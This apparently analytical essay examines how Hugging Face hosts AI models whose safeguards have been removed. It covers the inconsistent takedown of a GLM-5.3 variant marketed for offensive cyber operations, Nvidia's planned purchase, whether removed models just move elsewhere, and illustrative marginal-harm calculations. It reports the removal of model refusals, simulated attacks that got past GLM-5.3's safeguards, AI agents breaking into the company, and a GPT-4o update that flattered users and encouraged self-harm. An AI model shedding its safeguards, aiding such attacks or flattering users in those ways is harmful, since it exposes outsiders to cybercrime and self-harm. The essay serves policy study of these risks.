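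GitHub has a similar problem with programs that both attackers and security researchers use. It allows them because researchers learn from them, and restricts access only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. It is stricter about AI tools for making child abuse material, terrorist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent, and bans projects that even suggest such a use. When judging these projects, GitHub considers their context, including how their makers configure and market them.

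### One removal and many exceptions

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. In early October, the company took down one of them, a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker openly marketed for offensive cyber operations.

Other models from the same uploader stayed on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards. Its maker says it refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Users have to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader's version also stayed up, although its description says it was built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers claim it produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

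Hugging Face may have removed the model because of how its maker advertised it, since an explicit title is the easiest evidence of purpose to find. If so, uploaders can avoid removal by giving the same weights a milder title, though a beginner looking for a hacking tool would then be less likely to find one. But this motive wouldn't explain why the second uploader's version stayed up. A simpler explanation is that Hugging Face responds to individual complaints and doesn't search for similar models.

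Removing a derivative also achieves less if the model it was built from is nearly as dangerous. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards of the original GLM-5.3 in most of their simulated attacks, and anyone can still download that model.

Hugging Face had enforced its rules unevenly before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models said making models for "political purposes" violated the terms of some underlying software. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, which violated the site's policy.

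Some inconsistency is probably unavoidable on a site with millions of models, and Hugging Face says it weighs the tensions in each context. But the Xi case should worry supporters of pluralism, because a host that can remove a hacking model can also remove political satire, and a community whose model disappears may never learn which rule it broke.

Hugging Face also has its own reasons to tolerate models with fewer restrictions. In July 2026, a system of AI agents broke into the company's computers. Boudier (2026) recounts in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this didn't work. Such analysis involves giving a model large amounts of real attack material, which looks much like asking for help with an attack. Boudier recommends that companies set up their own open model before they need one.

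Outside experts disagree about how freely people should be able to remove a model's safeguards. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doesn't think the benefits of models without safeguards outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, wants a middle way in which people can customise a model without removing almost all its limits. Hugging Face's policy doesn't yet have a rule about how many safeguards a derivative must keep.

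### Nvidia's planned purchase

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the sale still needs regulators' approval, though some accounts describe it as complete. Nvidia therefore didn't own the site when Hugging Face removed the model in October, and there is no sign that Nvidia influenced the decision.

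Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and won't require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. The announcement says Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation on the site, but doesn't mention its content policy or models without safeguards.

Nvidia's interests could make enforcement looser or stricter. It sells chips to people who run models, and it organised an open letter against restricting open weights, so it has reasons to leave most forks alone. But its size also makes it a more attractive target for lawsuits and political pressure, and it might remove controversial models to avoid them. Those removals could include models with unusual politics as well as hacking tools.

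Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of one of the main channels for distributing AI models, and whether Nvidia could use the site against its rivals. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and the deal would make it the owner of the site where its competitors publish theirs. Communities that fork models to depend less on large companies would then rely on one of the largest to host their work.

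### Whether removal only moves the files

A common objection to removing models is that people will just upload them elsewhere. The best evidence for this comes from Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models that generate images of real people, many of which users had made for pornography. 404 Media found that users organised a campaign to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

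Smaller cases follow the same pattern. The account behind the fake Llama model returned under a new name within five hours, though Hugging Face disabled all 13 of its uploads that day. According to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, Hugging Face disabled five other malicious models in November 2026, some of which their makers had advertised as "uncensored", but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, a popular tool for running models at home.

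But these cases show only that files survive, not that as many people keep using them. Civitai also warned its users before deleting anything, so they had time to prepare, and they could move to an even larger site. Models removed from Hugging Face would have to move to a smaller one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that Hugging Face's rivals have far fewer users and that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on one of them, ModelScope. Those rivals could grow if Hugging Face became much stricter.

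Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between doing that and offering the modified model to everyone. Removing unrestricted models from hosting platforms is therefore more likely to stop casual users than skilled attackers. It could also reduce downloads quickly at first, because nearly 86 per cent of downloads of unrestricted models come from 20 accounts. The owners could open new accounts but would have to rebuild their followings.

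On 3 October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one unrestricted model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that runs models for other people. Unrestricted models made up about 0.4 per cent of everything on Hugging Face at the time, and at that rate 529 random models would include about two. Their share of the language models there must be higher, so OpenRouter probably does have proportionally fewer, but a count of one can't show how many fewer. A company that runs a model has more reason to be careful than a site that stores files, because it pays for the computing and has its name on the service. People who want unrestricted models may also prefer to run them privately.

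A better test would measure how many downloads move when a site removes a model:

displacement = extra downloads elsewhere / downloads lost on the original site

If the model had 10,000 downloads a month before its removal, and copies on other sites then gain 9,000 monthly downloads, displacement is 0.9 and the removal has achieved little. If the copies gain only 2,000, displacement is 0.2, and most people have stopped looking or settled for something else. Researchers would have to count copies under new names, and would miss copies that people share privately.

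The October removal is a small natural experiment, because a similar model from the same uploader stayed up. Hugging Face could check whether downloads of the second model jumped when the first disappeared. In a stronger test, it would list models that break the rules and remove a random half of them, without warning, a month before the rest. If downloads of the remaining models and of copies elsewhere hardly rose, the objection would look much weaker. Researchers would still need evidence from crime forums and police investigations to learn whether the people who gave up had been planning any harm.

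## How far software and blockchain forks predict model forks

Software and blockchain forks predict fairly well how people maintain model forks, but are a poor guide to how much harm one could do. In all three fields, most forks get few users and little maintenance. An abandoned program or coin mostly hurts the people who chose it, whereas an abandoned model without safeguards still works and can help someone hurt strangers. Every fork that suits some group better adds to the benefit of pluralism, but the risk of serious misuse depends mainly on the most capable unrestricted model available.

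### Five differences

| | Software forks | Blockchain forks | Model forks | Bias in a prediction about models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of a bad fork | Mostly its users | Coin holders and exchanges | Often people who never used it | Too little harm |
| What happens after neglect | The program slowly stops fitting newer systems | The ledger halts if nobody runs it | The file works as before | Too short a life, for good and bad forks |
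| Gain from gathering on one version | Moderate | Very large | Small | Too little lasting variety |
| Merging improvements back | Possible but uncommon | Possible but slow | Seldom practical | Slightly too much sharing |
| Means to rebuild the original | Full source code | Code and ledger | Weights, usually without the training data | Too much independence |

Modified models have already hurt outsiders. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) judged in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open models added considerably to the risk of sexual images made without consent, but little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws. They made the judgement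 about software flaws more than two years before GLM-5.3.

Neglect limits the damage from a bad coin, because a ledger stops when nobody runs it, but an abandoned model still works on any computer that can load the file. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, received 3.5 per cent of the downloads of models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025. Developers can't withdraw such copies. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which has over 3 million downloads a month.

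Useful forks also last longer for the same reason. If the Basque team stopped work tomorrow, its model would still write Basque, though it would have no information about later events. Low upkeep is therefore less worrying in a language model than in a cryptocurrency.

After a blockchain fork, one chain usually ended up with nearly all the value, which is unsurprising because a coin is worth little unless other people accept it. A Basque speaker, though, loses almost nothing if the neighbours use a different AI model. Kapoor and colleagues note that heavy customisation splits up use and weakens economies of scale. But people can share much of the work by building on the same few upstream models.

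Software developers rarely merged changes between forks, so the difficulty of merging changes between model forks matters less than it seems. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of nine popular JavaScript projects in which only 14 per cent of active forks had contributed anything back. Kapoor and colleagues say that combining the weights of separately trained models might eventually recover some of the lost sharing.

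Urgent repairs are a bigger problem, because a repair to an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that one flaw in a popular upstream model can therefore cause failures in many products. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3.

The last difference makes model forks more dependent on the upstream company than software forks are. LibreOffice's developers had OpenOffice's source code, so they could rewrite any part of it. A group that forks Llama gets the weights but not the data used to train them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Even with the data, few communities could afford to train a model from scratch.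 Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models cost about $6 million, and Bengio and colleagues say leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the most durable protections, according to Tse and colleagues, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. Only someone who trains the model from scratch can filter thoroughly, so a community that has only the weights must rely on weaker methods.

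### Benefits add up, but misuse depends on the best model

Suppose *n* people prefer a particular variant, and *v* is how much better it is for each of them than the next best version they could use. The benefit of pluralism is the total over all variants:

benefit = *n*₁*v*₁ + *n*₂*v*₂ + *n*₃*v*₃ + …

Ten language versions that each serve 5,000 people therefore bring about ten times the benefit of one. But ten equally capable unrestricted models give a criminal roughly the same help as one, because the criminal only needs the best. If *c* is a model's ability to help with a given crime, the risk depends mostly on:

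highest available capability = max(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, …)

The survival rates of software forks can help predict how many useful model forks will last, but they are of very little use for predicting misuse, because most of the danger remains even if 99 unrestricted models disappear and only the most capable one survives.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release by the most a well-resourced group could get the model to do, even if it behaves well as published, because one skilled team can publish its altered version for everyone else. They also think a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability if its weights are open, since the developer can't control who uses it.

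The maximum is only an approximation. It makes more sense to ask which model is the best available to a particular kind of misuser for a particular purpose. The largest models need expensive computers, so a beginner with a laptop may have to use a much weaker model than an organised gang can run. A less capable model specialised for fraud could also be more useful to a fraudster than the best general one. The number of copies also matters, because a hundred are harder to remove from the internet than one.

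### A worked example

Kapoor and colleagues argue that an open model's risk should be measured by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other tools. A simple version is:

added harm = would-be misusers × share without an equally capable alternative × expected harm from each

The expected harm from each misuser can be broken down further:

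expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the same kinds of quantities in nine models of cyberattacks. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Illustrative figures for one year | First unrestricted variant | Hundredth of equal capability | First at a new capability level |
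|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be misusers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share without an equally capable alternative | 30% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Expected harm from each | $500 | $500 | $20,000 |
| **Added harm** | **$1.5 million** | **$5,000** | **$190 million** |
| People who benefit | 40,000 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Added benefit to each | $50 | $5 | $200 |
| **Added benefit** | **$2 million** | **$10,000** | **$40 million** |

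In the first two columns, each misuser makes five attempts with a 1 per cent chance of success, and each success does $10,000 of damage. The more capable model in the last column raises the chance to 2 per cent and the damage to $200,000.

The hundredth variant does little harm because almost everyone who wants such a model already has one. 38,000 releases like it would add as much harm as the single model at a new capability level. It also brings little benefit, because legitimate users can choose from the other 99. But a version for a neglected language that served 5,000 people and was worth $100 a year to each would bring $500,000 a year in benefits, and it would add almost no harm if its safeguards survived the retraining.

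Small changes can reverse the result for the first unrestricted variant. If 45 per cent of misusers had no equally capable alternative, the added harm would be $2.25 million, more than the benefit. The result for the new capability level is less sensitive, but the benefit would exceed the harm if the expected harm from each misuser were $4,000 instead of $20,000.

A fivefold error is quite possible. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a similar calculation for a scenario in which AI helps lone attackers start epidemics. His 90 per cent range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year,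 about a 250-fold difference. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumption people disagree about than for settling whether a model is safe to release.

Comparing each release only with the previous one can also hide a large increase in harm. If each of ten releases raises the total harm by 10 per cent, none looks alarming, but together they multiply it by about 2.6. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. A developer could also compare each new model with what was available at a fixed date, such as two years earlier.

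### Two real releases

OpenAI's gpt-oss was fairly close to the hundredth variant, at least in biology. Before OpenAI released it, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested altered versions to see what a skilled and well-funded misuser might get from it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The altered versions did slightly better than existing open models on some biology tests, but worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level. The researchers hadn't altered the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison may have exaggerated what gpt-oss added. However, they were assessing their own company's product, and their results contributed to its decision to release the model.

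GLM-5.3 came closer to being the first model at a new capability level. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models and about level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Closed models this capable therefore already existed, but their developers could restrict access and block misuse.

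Attackers could already get past the original GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, so removing them probably added less harm than publishing the model did. It is still unclear how much harm the release has caused. Nathan Lambert had argued that even an open release of Claude Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine, but he reconsidered after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still mostly thinks such a release would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk, but says he is nervous about this view. A rise in reported vulnerabilities doesn't settle the question, because defenders also look for flaws and report them.

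The lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is some evidence that past open-weight models weren't extremely dangerous, so *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes a little too far when it warns that this record isn't evidence of safety. But the record is much weaker evidence about a model that can do things no earlier open model could.

### What defenders gain

The calculation above leaves out attacks that open models help prevent. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

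This is a serious objection, because a defender's gain also depends on the most capable model available. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, against the July break-in, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a risk research organisation, called this claim overstated.

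In the example, an open model at a new capability level would have to prevent more than $150 million of harm for its benefits to outweigh its costs. This total should include only harm from attacks that defenders couldn't have stopped with closed models. Open models might prevent a lot of such harm for organisations that can't send private data to another company, or whose security questions closed models refuse to answer. They would prevent less of it if developers gave more defenders early access to closed models.

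After finding a flaw, defenders must also repair it and get the repair to everyone. Publishing the repair can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use fixes Mozilla had published, but not yet delivered to users, to attack six recent versions of Firefox. Faster updates would help defenders, so the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on how software companies respond.

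### Abuse of power by closed developers

Another objection is that the example includes crimes committed with open models but not what closed developers might do with their power, such as slanting political answers or cutting off their critics.

The calculation should include the harms that open models prevent, which could be large. If open models protected 100 million people from abuses that would otherwise cost each of them $2 a year, the benefit would be $200 million a year, enough on its own to outweigh the added harm from the model at a new capability level.

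However, people don't necessarily need the most capable open model to have an alternative to a company they distrust. One that is six months behind can still discuss politics, draft a newspaper article or run a school's tutoring service. Delaying the release of a dangerous model may therefore preserve most of this protection, while banning open weights would not. The argument for delay is weaker if a company can gain a lasting advantage in those six months, for example by using its model to build the next one much faster than anyone else can.

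Communities can leave a closed developer without removing a model's safeguards, so concern about power is a much better argument for publishing weights than for hosting every unrestricted copy.

### Whether unpatched flaws are a fair match

Choi and colleagues found unpatched flaws in most coins, which looks like good evidence that people who fork models will neglect safeguards too. In both cases, users usually can't see that a protection is missing, and a fork's developer may not know about the gap or may lack the time to fix it.

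The comparison works best when a safeguard disappears by accident, for example when a clinic retrains a model on its records. The clinic's own patients would then bear much of the risk, and regular testing could reveal the problem.

The comparison with software and blockchain forks works badly when someone removes a model's safeguards on purpose. A flaw in a coin lets an attacker steal from its users, whereas a model without safeguards may help its users attack other people. The coin's developers would normally want to fix the flaw if they knew about it, so better update tools would help them. Those tools wouldn't help with an unrestricted model, because its maker regards the missing refusals as the model's main attraction.

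Blockchain forks can help predict how often protections will lapse through neglect, but not how often people will remove them or how much harm will follow. Even for software, past experience may understate the risk now that AI can turn a published fix into an attack. Users of Bitcoin's forks have sometimes waited years for a fix, while Firefox users wait only for the next update.
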